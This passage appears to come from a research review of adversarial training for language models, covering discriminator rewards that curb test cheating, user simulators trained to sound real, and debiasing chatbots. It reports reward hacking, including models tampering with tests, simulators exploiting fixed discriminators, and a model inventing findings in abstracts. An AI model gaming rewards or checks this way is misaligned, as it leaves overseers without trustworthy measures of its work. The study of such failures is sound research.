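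VARL's model started to cheat around step 30 but soon stopped. The formula for an ideal discriminator explains why. If half of the passing outputs cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, a cheating output scores $0.1/(0.1+0.5)$, or 0.17, and an honest one scores $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, or 0.64. But the two scores would be equal once cheating fell to 10% of passing outputs, so the formula does not explain a rate as low as 1%. Stored outputs from the burst of cheating may help explain the lower rate, because they work like the persistent negatives added to GAD.

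The result is encouraging but depends on most demonstrations being honest. The approach has a precedent in music. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) combined a task reward with a retrained discriminator that judged whether the model's chords were realistic.

### An independent test

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with only the discriminator's probability and used VARL's product reward as a baseline. They tested both methods on four-digit multiplication, *Countdown-Code*, and working out a molecule's formula from a text code for its structure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, or of passed tests for *Countdown-Code*.

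| Training | Multiplication | *Countdown-Code* | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training on reference answers | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Checker only | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Checker times discriminator | 92.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
| Discriminator only, same size as generator | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| Discriminator only, largest reported | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

Multiplying by the discriminator's score lowered performance by about a point or less on the first two tasks and improved it on the third. This supports the claim that VARL need not lower task performance, although these answers leave little room for style. The models also rarely tampered with the test in *Countdown-Code*, but they had not trained on cheating demonstrations, so this is weak evidence of how well VARL defends against cheating.

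Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator alone does not teach correctness, but their discriminator was the same size as the generator. In the last row, a larger discriminator, with 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other tasks, taught correct answers from examples alone. The models trained this way did slightly better than the ones that used the checker, but Bou and colleagues also trained them for longer, which may explain the difference.

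They also trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants from the title alone. When biomedical researchers compared each abstract with a real one, they mistook the real one for the machine's 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Five language models made that mistake only 35% of the time. Later abstracts supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings, which the model must have invented because it had no results to work from. The discriminator had taught the model what a convincing abstract contains but could not check whether the contents were true.

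### What VARL still needs

Damani and colleagues say their safeguards reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it. VARL requires a checker and a moderate number of demonstrations, and they have not tested it with few demonstrations.

The discriminator cannot supervise behaviour that the feature map leaves out. In bug fixing and *Countdown-Code*, the feature map leaves out the reasoning, so the discriminator cannot keep it readable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that Llama and Gemma models produced less legible reasoning after training on checkable rewards than after likelihood training, but Qwen models did not.

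### Naming the features in advance

VARL's discriminator is a language model, so it gives a score without a reason. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method with a discriminator whose scoring can be inspected. PARED reduces each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression with 44 weights on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The only reward is the discriminator's log-probability that the response is a demonstration, with no checker.

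Wiliński and colleagues took their demonstrations from GPT-5.1 rather than from people. They asked it to answer 2,000 prompts once for adults and once for children, and fitted a separate discriminator for each audience. A language model then compared a trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original. After likelihood training on the demonstrations, the trained model won 79.0% of the comparisons that were not ties, and adding PARED raised this to 85.8%. Replacing PARED with a direct reward for helpfulness and harmlessness gave 73.8%. With a Gemma model, the direct reward did better than PARED, winning 75.9% against 61.8%.

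When Wiliński and colleagues froze the discriminator, average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The weights on length were strongly positive for both audiences, which revealed the problem. When they refitted the discriminator regularly, average length stayed near 650 tokens.

Even 44 weights take some work to interpret, because the effect of length depends on the other features. Leaving aside the topics, lengthening a response for children from 512 to 1,024 tokens nearly triples the odds that the frozen discriminator classifies it as a demonstration when its helpfulness and harmlessness scores are both 9 out of 10. If the harmlessness score is 3 instead, the odds rise by only about half.

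The weights also do not explain why PARED improved the model after likelihood training. The judge preferred the resulting responses even though they moved further from the demonstrations on the eight features taken together. At least part of the gain must therefore come from something other than closer matching, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour certain styles or lengths.

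### Matching features without a discriminator

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, removed the discriminator altogether. In *energy-based fine-tuning*, a frozen copy of the original model reads each text, and its internal activations serve as the features. The generator writes $n$ continuations of a passage, and continuation $\hat y_j$ earns

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k),$$

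where $y$ is the reference continuation. The first term rewards resemblance to the reference, and the second penalises resemblance to the generator's other attempts.

Suppose people end a story happily half the time and sadly half the time, and the features of the two endings are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the generator almost always writes happy endings, another happy ending receives a reward of $2 \times 0.5 - 2 = -1$ on average, while a sad one receives $2 \times 0.5 - 0 = 1$. The reward discourages mode collapse without a second model that must be retrained as the generator changes.

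Jelassi and colleagues used energy-based fine-tuning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. With greedy decoding, the model solved 54.8% of benchmark problems, compared with 48.3% after likelihood training and 53.5% after training on test results. Its loss on new reference solutions fell from 0.34 to 0.21. Training on test results raised that loss to 0.77, so that model learned to solve more problems but moved away from how the reference solutions were written. When the training data was raw code without tests, energy-based fine-tuning solved 54.8% of problems and likelihood training solved 50.4%. The largest models tested had 7 billion parameters, and training used very short continuations (eight tokens in the main coding runs), so the experiments do not show whether the method can control the style of a long answer.

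The learned attribute is easiest to inspect in PARED because each weight belongs to a feature or a pair of features, though its five topics are statistical groupings that differ from run to run. With VARL, a person can read the story descriptions that the discriminator compares, but has to infer from the scores what the discriminator rewards. The activations in energy-based fine-tuning have no names. But someone must choose PARED's features beforehand, and its eight numbers would barely distinguish a small bug fix from a rewrite of the same length. VARL's discriminator learned that difference from the human fixes without anyone naming it.

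## Can a discriminator make simulated users talk like real ones?

Developers often test a chatbot on *simulated users*, language models that play the person asking for help. Tests on real people are slow and expensive, and a faulty chatbot may mislead or upset them. The simplest simulated user is an ordinary assistant model told to act like a user, but these models write more carefully and cooperate more readily than real users do.

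In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) told models that users make typos, avoid typing and spread information over several messages. Two of the prompted models still revealed 70% to 77% of the request in the first message, compared with 56% for real users. Real users typically used 34 words to convey each part of a request, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol used 83.

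An agreeable user can also hide a chatbot's faults. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, studied Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. Prompted simulators rarely disagreed or got angry with Ash. GPT-5 found problems in 3.02% of Ash's messages to real users, but in only 0.98% to 2.54% of its messages to prompted simulators.

If developers also train a chatbot on simulated users, it can learn to exploit their faults. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, found that prompted simulators may accept wrong answers or give away the solution. They prove that a chatbot's total reward with simulated users can differ from its reward with real ones by at most

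$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i,$$

where $H$ is the number of turns, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward per turn and $\delta_i$ the simulator's error at turn $i$. Early errors count more because they affect all later turns. If the error is the same at every turn, the sum is $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten, so doubling the length of a conversation nearly quadruples the worst case.

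Likelihood training on real users' messages makes simulators less polished, but it can also make them repeat themselves or forget their task. Adversarial training is one way to correct this. Dockes (2021) built a user simulator based on a GAN, which the dissertation, *Building a Conversational User Simulator*, describes as the first. The newer systems start from large language models.

### Finding the message that gives the simulator away

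Zhu and colleagues' method, Direct Iterative Adversarial Learning (DIAL), starts with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned on 160,000 sessions with Ash. To simulate a session, the model receives a real user's profile, summaries of earlier sessions and a summary of the session it should imitate. An 8-billion-parameter discriminator reads the conversation and estimates after each user message the probability $p_t$ that the session is real. The message's score is the change in the log-odds:

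$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

Suppose the discriminator estimates an 80% chance that a session is real, and the estimate falls to 30% after the simulated user writes, "Thank you, that is a very insightful question." That message scores −2.23, the change in log-odds. If "idk, maybe" would have raised the estimate to 85%, it would have scored 0.35. The scores in a session add up to the total change in log-odds, so each message's score reflects only its own effect on the estimate. Li and colleagues had needed many sampled completions to get comparable scores for single words.

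DIAL takes the two lowest-scoring messages in a session and has the simulator write eight alternatives to each. It ranks the alternatives by score and pairs better messages with worse ones. It keeps a pair only if the better message has a positive score and the worse one a negative score, which removes pairs where both messages look about equally real.

### Learning from pairs

The simulator learns from these pairs by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method for training a language model on preferences without policy gradient. Let $u_c$ be the chosen message, $u_r$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the simulator in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed copy from the previous round. For each pair, the loss is

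$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_r)}\right),$$

where both models also receive the conversation so far. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again. In GAD it trains the discriminator to score one reply above another, while here it trains the simulator to make one message more probable relative to the other.

Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. At the start of a round, the simulator and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "idk, maybe" and halves that of the polite message, the logarithms of the ratios differ by $\log 4$, and the loss falls to 0.22. This stage uses only the discriminator's ranking of the two messages, not the size of its scores.

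After each round, Zhu and colleagues generate new sessions, train a new discriminator on them and collect new pairs. They argue that this prevents reward hacking, because the simulator learns from a fixed set of comparisons and cannot keep searching for text that one discriminator overrates. The argument is plausible, but they do not compare DIAL with a policy gradient version. Each round takes about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 55 hours for the initial fine-tuning.

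### Did the simulated users become more realistic?

Zhu and colleagues ran three rounds. They also had each simulator talk to the same 14 chatbots that real users had talked to, and compared how often GPT-5 found problems in the simulated and real sessions. The last measure in the table is the KL divergence between the distributions of problem types in real and simulated sessions, where lower is better.

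| Simulator | Share of distinct word pairs | Correlation with real problem rates | Divergence in problem types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama | 0.651 | 0.629 | 0.542 |
| Likelihood training | 0.728 | 0.528 | 0.671 |
| DIAL, round 1 | 0.839 | 0.685 | 0.630 |
| DIAL, round 2 | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.318 |
| DIAL, round 3 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.148 |
| Real users | 0.861 | – | – |

DIAL restored most of the variety that likelihood training had lost. More data had not restored it, since the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.782 after fine-tuning on 40,000 sessions to 0.728 after 160,000. But variety is not enough for realism. The prompted model Kimi-K2 scored 0.851 on this measure, closer to real users than any version of DIAL, but its correlation with real problem rates was only 0.564.

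The correlations suggest that DIAL's simulated users are better at showing which chatbots will cause problems, but with only 14 chatbots, the correlations are imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.51 to 0.94 for the best DIAL simulator and about 0 to 0.83 for the likelihood-trained one. GPT-5's labels are also noisy. A person who checked 100 real sessions agreed with only 45% of the problems GPT-5 had flagged, although GPT-5 missed only 14% of the problems the person found. Agreement between real and simulated sessions therefore partly means that GPT-5 made similar mistakes on both.

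The simulated users remained detectable after adversarial training, although Zhu and colleagues describe the fall in discriminator accuracy as dramatic. Accuracy was still about 75% overall. It was close to chance after the first turn and 87% to 90% after 25 turns, so small signs seem to add up over a long session. These discriminators were each trained on only 1,600 sessions, and a larger training set might have made them more accurate.

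Four annotators had two minutes per pair to tell a real session from a simulated one. They were right 67% of the time after likelihood training, and 64%, 56% and 55% after the three rounds of DIAL. There were only 100 judgments per simulator, so the improvement in the simulators is suggestive but not certain.

A final test used three chatbots that the developers had retrained to cause fewer problems. All three became worse in simulation. With real users, one became clearly worse, another showed a small increase that could be chance, and the third improved slightly, from 1.54% to 1.42%. Zhu and colleagues say that the trends agreed for all three, but their figures show agreement for only two. This test also used the likelihood-trained simulator, so the result is not evidence for or against DIAL.

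### Sounding natural while finishing a task

A simulated user in a test often has a specific task, such as asking for help to plan a cybersecurity workshop. If the simulator leaves out half of the requirements, the chatbot may fail through no fault of its own. Gul and colleagues' simulator, UserLM-2.0, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they first trained on user messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then used GRPO to reward whole conversations with an assistant, up to six user messages long:

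$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

Quality is 0 if the simulator repeats its instructions or an earlier message, or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's sub-goals that the user conveys. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 if not. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation after covering everything, and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too early.

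VARL multiplies resemblance by correctness, whereas this formula adds naturalness to coverage. The sum could therefore favour natural conversations that leave out sub-goals. A conversation that sounds human but covers only three of five sub-goals and ends early earns $0.6 + 1 - 0.2 = 1.4$, while one that sounds like a machine but covers all five and ends properly earns 1.2. The discriminator reduces this risk because it is given the task description alongside the user's messages, and users in real conversations carry out the whole task. When Gul and colleagues removed the coverage and termination rewards, coverage still rose from 76.0% to 89.8%, though the simulator ended only 30% of its conversations.

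The discriminator has 395 million parameters, about a twentieth of the simulator's size. Its input excludes the assistant's replies because WildChat's assistants write differently from the one used in training, and an early version could identify every simulated conversation from that difference alone. Gul and colleagues retrain the discriminator every 25 steps, taking half of the examples from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones.

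With a fixed discriminator, the simulator maximised its naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing fewer, longer messages. With retraining, new discriminators could recognise simulated conversations from both the latest and earlier stages. The simulator continued to fool old discriminators as it learned to fool new ones, so it was not just cycling between old strategies.

### What counts as a natural conversation

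Gul and colleagues call a conversation *valid* if it passes the quality check, ends explicitly, covers at least 80% of the sub-goals and sounds natural. It counts as natural if it scores at least 50% on any one of three detectors. They trained the first detector on the simulator under test and the second on a mixture of all the simulators. The third is Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. The table shows each detector's average score for human-likeness, then the shares of natural and valid conversations, all in percent.

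| Simulator | Own detector | General detector | Pangram | Natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 0.3 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| SFTUser-14B, best earlier simulator | 10.7 | 19.0 | 32.0 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 before reward training | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| Task rewards only | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0 | 20.7 |
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
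| Prompted judge, rating | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Prompted judge, comparison | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, more than three times as often as the best earlier simulator. But likelihood training alone reached 27.8%, and most of the later gain came from the simulator doing the task better. Coverage rose from 76% to 88%, and the share of conversations with an explicit ending rose from 63% to 83%.

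After reward training, the simulator's share of natural conversations rose by less than four percentage points, and its stricter scores fell. Its score dropped from 25.3% to 9.4% on its own detector and from 50.7% to 36.1% on the general detector. It improved only on Pangram, which its developers trained to recognise the writing of AI assistants, not simulated users. In this test, Pangram processed little more than the first 100 words of most conversations.

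The rule that a conversation needs to pass only one detector therefore matters a great deal. UserLM-2.0's conversations average 9.4% on its own detector, so at most 19% of them can have scored 50% or more. If a conversation had to pass all three detectors, UserLM-2.0's valid share could not exceed 19%, though the other simulators' shares would be low too.

With task rewards alone and no discriminator, all three scores were lower than with the full reward, and the share of natural conversations fell to 42.0%. The discriminator seems to have prevented much of the damage from the task rewards, but not to have made the simulator more natural than it was at the start.

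Complex tasks remain difficult. On tasks with seven sub-goals, UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 12.6% of the time, compared with less than 1% for every earlier simulator and 82% for real users.

### A prompted model as the judge

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, took a different approach, with no trained discriminator. Their method, Turing-RL, imitates a particular person's next message. Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, reads that person's earlier messages and the current conversation. It then compares the simulator's message with the real one and gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real message is clearly the person's) to 7 (the simulated one is). The reward is

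$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

A score of 4 means undecided and earns 0.5, while 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because early versions had learned to write messages that the judge scored as much more convincing than real ones. They also penalised messages much shorter or longer than the real reply.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on chatbot conversations and, separately, on Reddit discussions. For comparison, they rewarded another copy for saying roughly what the real person had said. In the final test, 360 people read a user's earlier messages and chose which of two replies that user had written. The table shows how often participants chose the simulated reply, based on 600 choices per figure.

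| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

If the aim is to be indistinguishable from the real person, the ideal percentage is 50%, and likelihood training had already reached 49% on chat. Wang and colleagues treat a higher percentage as better, and by that standard the Turing reward did clearly better on chat, at 57%. But at that level, people preferred the simulated message to the real one, perhaps because it matched their impression of the user better than the user's own reply did. On Reddit, the Turing reward brought the simulator from 41% to 50%, but the reward for similar content worked about as well.

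The raters may also have missed differences that a better judge would notice. On a sample of 50 users from each source, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually identified the real message at least as accurately as the majority of raters. Turing-RL's messages were the hardest to tell from real ones for both the model and the raters.

### Why the two studies disagree about judges

Gul and colleagues conclude that prompted judges harm naturalness, and cite Turing-RL as an example of the approach. When they replaced their discriminator with a prompted judge, the share of natural conversations was 14.0% or 24.5%, depending on the version, compared with 42.0% with no naturalness reward. But their experiment differed from Turing-RL in several ways.

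| | Turing-RL | Judge versions of UserLM-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Text to judge | One message | All of a user's messages in a conversation |
| Size of judge | 397 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| Evidence about the user | That person's earlier messages | A task description and three example conversations |
| Comparison with real text | Always | In one of the two versions |
| Limit on length | Penalty based on the real reply | No separate penalty |
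| Test of success | Human raters and another prompted model | Trained detectors |

Length probably explains part of the disagreement. In Gul and colleagues' experiment, messages grew to an average of as many as 400 words, and a judge that ignores or rewards length does not curb that growth. Turing-RL's penalty discourages it, but subtracts at most 0.40 on chat and 0.25 on Reddit, so a strong enough preference for long messages in the judge could still outweigh it. The smaller judge was also weak. In a trial before training, it picked the real conversation only 71% of the time, even with the best version of its prompt.

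The tests also measure different things. A trained detector can learn that a simulator uses a certain phrase or message length slightly too often, which a person comparing two replies would not notice. Turing-RL might fail such a test, and human raters have not evaluated UserLM-2.0. A fair comparison would train the same simulator once with a strong prompted judge and once with a retrained discriminator, using the same length penalty, and test both versions with people and newly trained detectors.

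## Can adversarial training remove gender bias from dialogue?

A discriminator cannot remove a prejudice that its reference text contains, so removing gender bias from a chatbot calls for an attribute adversary. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a system with one, Debiased-Chat, in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*. Its training allows words such as "she" and "actress" to show that a reply is about a woman, but discourages the rest of the reply from showing this.

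### Comparing replies to paired messages

The test of success came from an earlier paper by the same group, *Does Gender Matter?* (2019). Liu, Dacon and colleagues gave chatbots pairs of messages that differed only in their gender words. One chatbot replied "He really is the sweetest" to "he has a really cute laugh", but "She cute but she is also kinda evil" when "he" was changed to "she".

Let $M$ be a measure that turns a reply into a number, such as 1 for an offensive reply and 0 for any other. Liu and colleagues call a chatbot fair on that measure if

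$$\mathbb{E}[M(\text{reply to male version})] = \mathbb{E}[M(\text{reply to female version})].$$

The researchers detected offensive replies with a classifier and scored sentiment from −1 to 1 with a standard tool. Because the sentiment tool is unreliable on short texts, they counted only replies above 0.8 as positive and only those below −0.8 as negative. They also counted career words, such as "engineer" and "office", and family words, such as "wedding" and "parent".

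To decide whether a difference could be chance, they computed

$$Z = \frac{\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_f}{\sqrt{S_m^2/n + S_f^2/n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average for each version, $S^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of pairs. A recurrent chatbot trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges gave offensive replies to 36.8% of the male versions and 40.1% of the female ones. With 300,000 pairs, the denominator is only 0.13 percentage points, so $Z$ is −26.6, far beyond the ±1.96 that corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

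The female versions also got more strongly negative replies (1.15% against 0.71%) and more family words (3.5 against 2.2 per hundred replies). The difference in career words was statistically significant only for a second chatbot, which picked its replies from a stored list.

Each pair changes the person the message is about, who need not be its author, so the results do not necessarily support Liu and colleagues' description of the chatbot as less friendly to women. The test also compares only averages, so a chatbot that insults the woman in one pair and the man in the next can pass. A chatbot that answers every message with "I don't know" can also pass.

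### Swapping words and merging vectors

*Does Gender Matter?* also tested two remedies that don't use an adversary. The first, *counterpart data augmentation*, copies each training exchange that contains gender words and swaps those words in the copy, so that "he" becomes "she" and "dad" becomes "mom". This enlarged the training set from 2.6 million exchanges to 4.2 million. The chatbot then gave offensive replies to 35.8% of the male versions and 37.3% of the female ones. The gap was half what it had been, but still significant.

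The second remedy, *word embedding regularisation*, adds a term to the likelihood loss:

$$L = L_{\text{likelihood}} + k\sum_{(w,w')} \lVert e_w - e_{w'} \rVert_2,$$

where $e_w$ and $e_{w'}$ are the vectors for a gender word and its counterpart. The term pulls the two vectors together. Once "he" and "she" have nearly the same vector, the chatbot can hardly tell the two versions of a message apart. It gave offensive replies to 22.98% of each, and every other measure in the test was also identical.

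That is perfectly fair by the definition above, but the chatbot has lost information it needs. In a later example, a chatbot trained this way answered a message about a sick boy with "I don't think she is." Liu and colleagues designed Debiased-Chat to avoid this loss and to preserve reasonable differences between replies about men and women.

### How Debiased-Chat separates two kinds of gender information

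They divide the signs of gender in a reply into two groups. *Unbiased gender features* are terms and phrases used specifically for one gender. *Biased gender features* are offensive or emotional expressions and stereotyped words associated with one gender. In "I'm sure she's a little jealous", "she" is an unbiased gender feature and "jealous" is a biased one.

Nobody can list every biased expression, so Liu and colleagues collected unbiased examples instead. They took sentences from the training data whose gender words were all male or all female, then removed any that were offensive, strongly positive or strongly negative, or that contained career or family words. This left about 288,000 sentences from Twitter.

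An autoencoder learns to rebuild these sentences from two vectors, with 200 numbers for gender and 800 for everything else, called the semantic vector. As in the divided representation of John and colleagues, a classifier and an adversary keep gender in the first vector and out of the second, and another such pair does the reverse for content words. (The paper calls all four discriminators.)

The filtered sentences contain few biased features, so the gender vector should learn to hold only acceptable ones. When the autoencoder later encodes a biased reply, the bias should end up in the semantic vector. It may not, because the filter removed insults and family words from the training text, and the autoencoder now has to sort them.

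The second stage trains the chatbot. The chatbot writes a reply, the autoencoder splits it into the two vectors, and two new networks, one for each vector, predict whether the message was about a man or a woman. The chatbot learns to write replies whose gender vector allows a correct prediction but whose semantic vector does not.

The use of family words shows how adversarial training could reduce bias. Before debiasing, the Twitter chatbot used 15.0 family words per hundred replies to messages about women and 3.2 per hundred replies to messages about men. If no reply contains more than one family word and both kinds of message are equally common, an adversary that detects a family word should predict "woman" with a probability of $15.0/(15.0+3.2)$, or 82%. The chatbot can bring this down to 50% by using family words equally often for both, or not at all.

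Each training round updates the adversary twice, then the chatbot twice, using Gumbel-softmax to pass the gradient through the words. The chatbot also keeps learning from human replies, including one update per round on exchanges whose messages contain no gender words. Training stops when the chatbot passes the paired-message test on a validation set.

The messages in this stage are not paired with gender-swapped versions, which creates a problem that the paper does not discuss. Suppose real messages about men mention football more often. A relevant reply will then mention football too, and the adversary can use that to predict "man". The chatbot is penalised for staying on the subject, even though its reply shows no prejudice. Training on both versions of each message would remove this penalty.

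### A loss that points the wrong way

The published loss for the adversary's part contradicts its stated purpose. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities that the adversary gives to the two genders, the paper defines

$$L_{D_2} = -(p_0 \log p_0 + p_1 \log p_1)$$

and adds this to the losses that training minimises. It states that minimising the expression brings the two probabilities close to even. But the expression is the entropy, which is largest when they are even. A chatbot that minimised it would make the adversary more certain of the gender, which is the opposite of hiding it. John and colleagues, whose objective the design adapts, subtract the entropy from their loss.

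The loss for the adversary that looks for content words has the same form and the same problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in Natural Languages* (Liu, 2022), the first author's dissertation, repeats both formulas and the explanation, so the problem is not confined to one version of the text.

The experiments may still have used the correct sign, though the evidence is indirect. After training, a new linear classifier identified the gender of Twitter sentences 97% of the time from the gender vector and 68% from the semantic vector. If the autoencoder had been trained to make the adversary certain, gender would probably be much easier to identify from the semantic vector. Anyone who implements the method from the printed formulas needs to reverse the sign.

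### What changed in the replies

Liu and colleagues compared Debiased-Chat with the two simpler remedies on 30,000 new pairs of messages. The table shows the Twitter results, with the figure for messages about men first and the figure for messages about women second.

| Measure | Original | Swapped words | Merged vectors | Debiased-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies (%) | 17.5 / 22.3 | 30.8 / 32.1 | 24.1 / 24.1 | 12.8 / 13.3 |
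| Positive replies (%) | 12.2 / 4.6 | 3.0 / 2.8 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 3.3 / 2.9 |
| Negative replies (%) | 0.37 / 1.87 | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.07 |
| Career words per 100 replies | 1.36 / 0.19 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.04 |
| Family words per 100 replies | 3.17 / 14.99 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training cut the gap between the rates of offensive replies about men and about women from 4.8 percentage points to 0.5, and both rates fell. The two simpler remedies also narrowed the gap, but they made replies about both groups more offensive, with a larger increase for men.

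The gap in positive replies also narrowed, but mostly because positive replies about men became rare. Their share fell by 8.9 points, while the share for women fell by 1.7 points from a much lower start. The remaining gap is small but statistically significant (p = 0.008). Similarly, the chatbot almost stopped mentioning family and careers, rather than learning to talk about men's families and women's careers. Lowering the higher figure satisfies the definition of fairness as well as raising the lower one does.

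On a second dataset, film discussions from Reddit, Debiased-Chat raised the share of positive replies from 0.34% to 0.75% for messages about men and from 0.24% to 0.77% for messages about women, so it does not always make replies less warm. Offensive replies fell from 21.3% to 17.4% for men and from 27.3% to 17.8% for women. Swapping words instead raised the offensive rates to 38.3% for men and 52.9% for women, and merging the vectors raised both to 48.1%.

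Debiased-Chat's replies were at least as varied as the original model's. On Twitter, the share of distinct word pairs rose from 2.9% to 3.5%, while swapping words cut it to 1.3%. Overlap with the human replies stayed about the same, rising slightly for single words and falling slightly for longer sequences. No human judges rated the replies.

The fairness results look more certain than they are, partly because significance depends on the number of pairs tested. The remaining gap in offence on Twitter has a p-value of 0.083, so it counts as fair. The same gap across the 300,000 pairs of *Does Gender Matter?* would give a $Z$ of about −5.5 and count as clear bias. A non-significant result therefore does not show that the replies are equally offensive.

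The second is variation between trained models, which these p-values don't account for because they measure only the effect of which messages happened to be in the test. *Does Gender Matter?* trained a chatbot of the same size on the same Twitter collection, and its offence rates were 36.8% and 40.1%, about twice those of the original model in the table. Differences in the test messages may explain part of this. However, swapping words should by itself bring the two original rates close to their average of about 20%, but it produced 31% and 32%. Chance differences between training runs may therefore explain some of the difference between methods, and the paper does not report repeated runs.

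### Who decides which differences are acceptable?

The paper shows the chatbots' replies to a message about a sick child. When the child was a boy, the original chatbot wrote "I'm sorry to hear that." Debiased-Chat wrote "He is a very handsome man." When the child was a girl, it wrote "I love her and she is a beautiful woman", then repeated the last part.

Liu and colleagues present these replies as a success because they differ by gender and contain words the system treats as unbiased features, namely "handsome", "man", "beautiful" and "woman". Many readers would see a new fault in a chatbot that answers news of an illness by commenting on the patient's looks. Some would also call praising girls for beauty a stereotype.

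The training objective encourages such replies because the classifier on the gender vector rewards the chatbot for making gender recognisable, whether or not it matters to the conversation. "She is a beautiful woman" therefore gets a much higher reward from this classifier than "I'm sorry to hear that", which contains no sign of gender. The classifier in phredGAN-d creates the same incentive to exaggerate a speaker's persona.

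Whoever writes the filter decides what counts as bias. Liu points out that developers can change the definition by building a new set of filtered sentences. A developer who considers remarks about appearance biased could filter them out, and the autoencoder should then treat "beautiful" as something to hide. But this works only for biases that the developer has thought of and can detect automatically, and the adversary was meant to avoid that difficulty.

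The system also recognises only two genders. According to a footnote in the 2020 paper, extending it to other genders is straightforward. The adversary would be easy to extend, but the data would not, because the method needs lists of words that identify each gender and a counterpart for every word in the test. Singular "they" has the same form as the plural, so a word list cannot find the sentences about non-binary people.

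### Changing the data instead

In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) started by examining the training data in LIGHT, a collection of conversations that crowdworkers wrote for characters in a fantasy game. In LIGHT, 73% of the gendered words were male, and there were 1.6 times as many male characters as female ones. One persona was a wife who spends her days "cooking and cleaning" for her husband.

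A chatbot trained on LIGHT exaggerated this imbalance. Even where the human reply contained only female words, nearly 78% of the gendered words in the chatbot's replies were male. One reply read "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

Dinan and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they swapped gendered words automatically. Second, they paid people to rewrite existing personas for the other gender, invent new personas and write 507 new conversations. Third, they labelled each training reply by whether it contained male words, female words, both or neither, so that the chatbot learned to follow the label. This third method is ordinary likelihood training with a control label, like the one Smith and colleagues later used for conversational styles.

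Collecting gender-balanced data was difficult. Dinan and colleagues asked workers for strong and diverse characters and gave an adventurous woman as an example, but the workers invented three times as many men as women. The researchers had to discard the new male characters to restore the balance.

The three remedies worked best together. A classifier classified 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the ordinary chatbot and 13.0% for the human replies. When the model was given the label for no gendered words, human judges found it harder to guess the speaker's gender and rated the conversations just as engaging.

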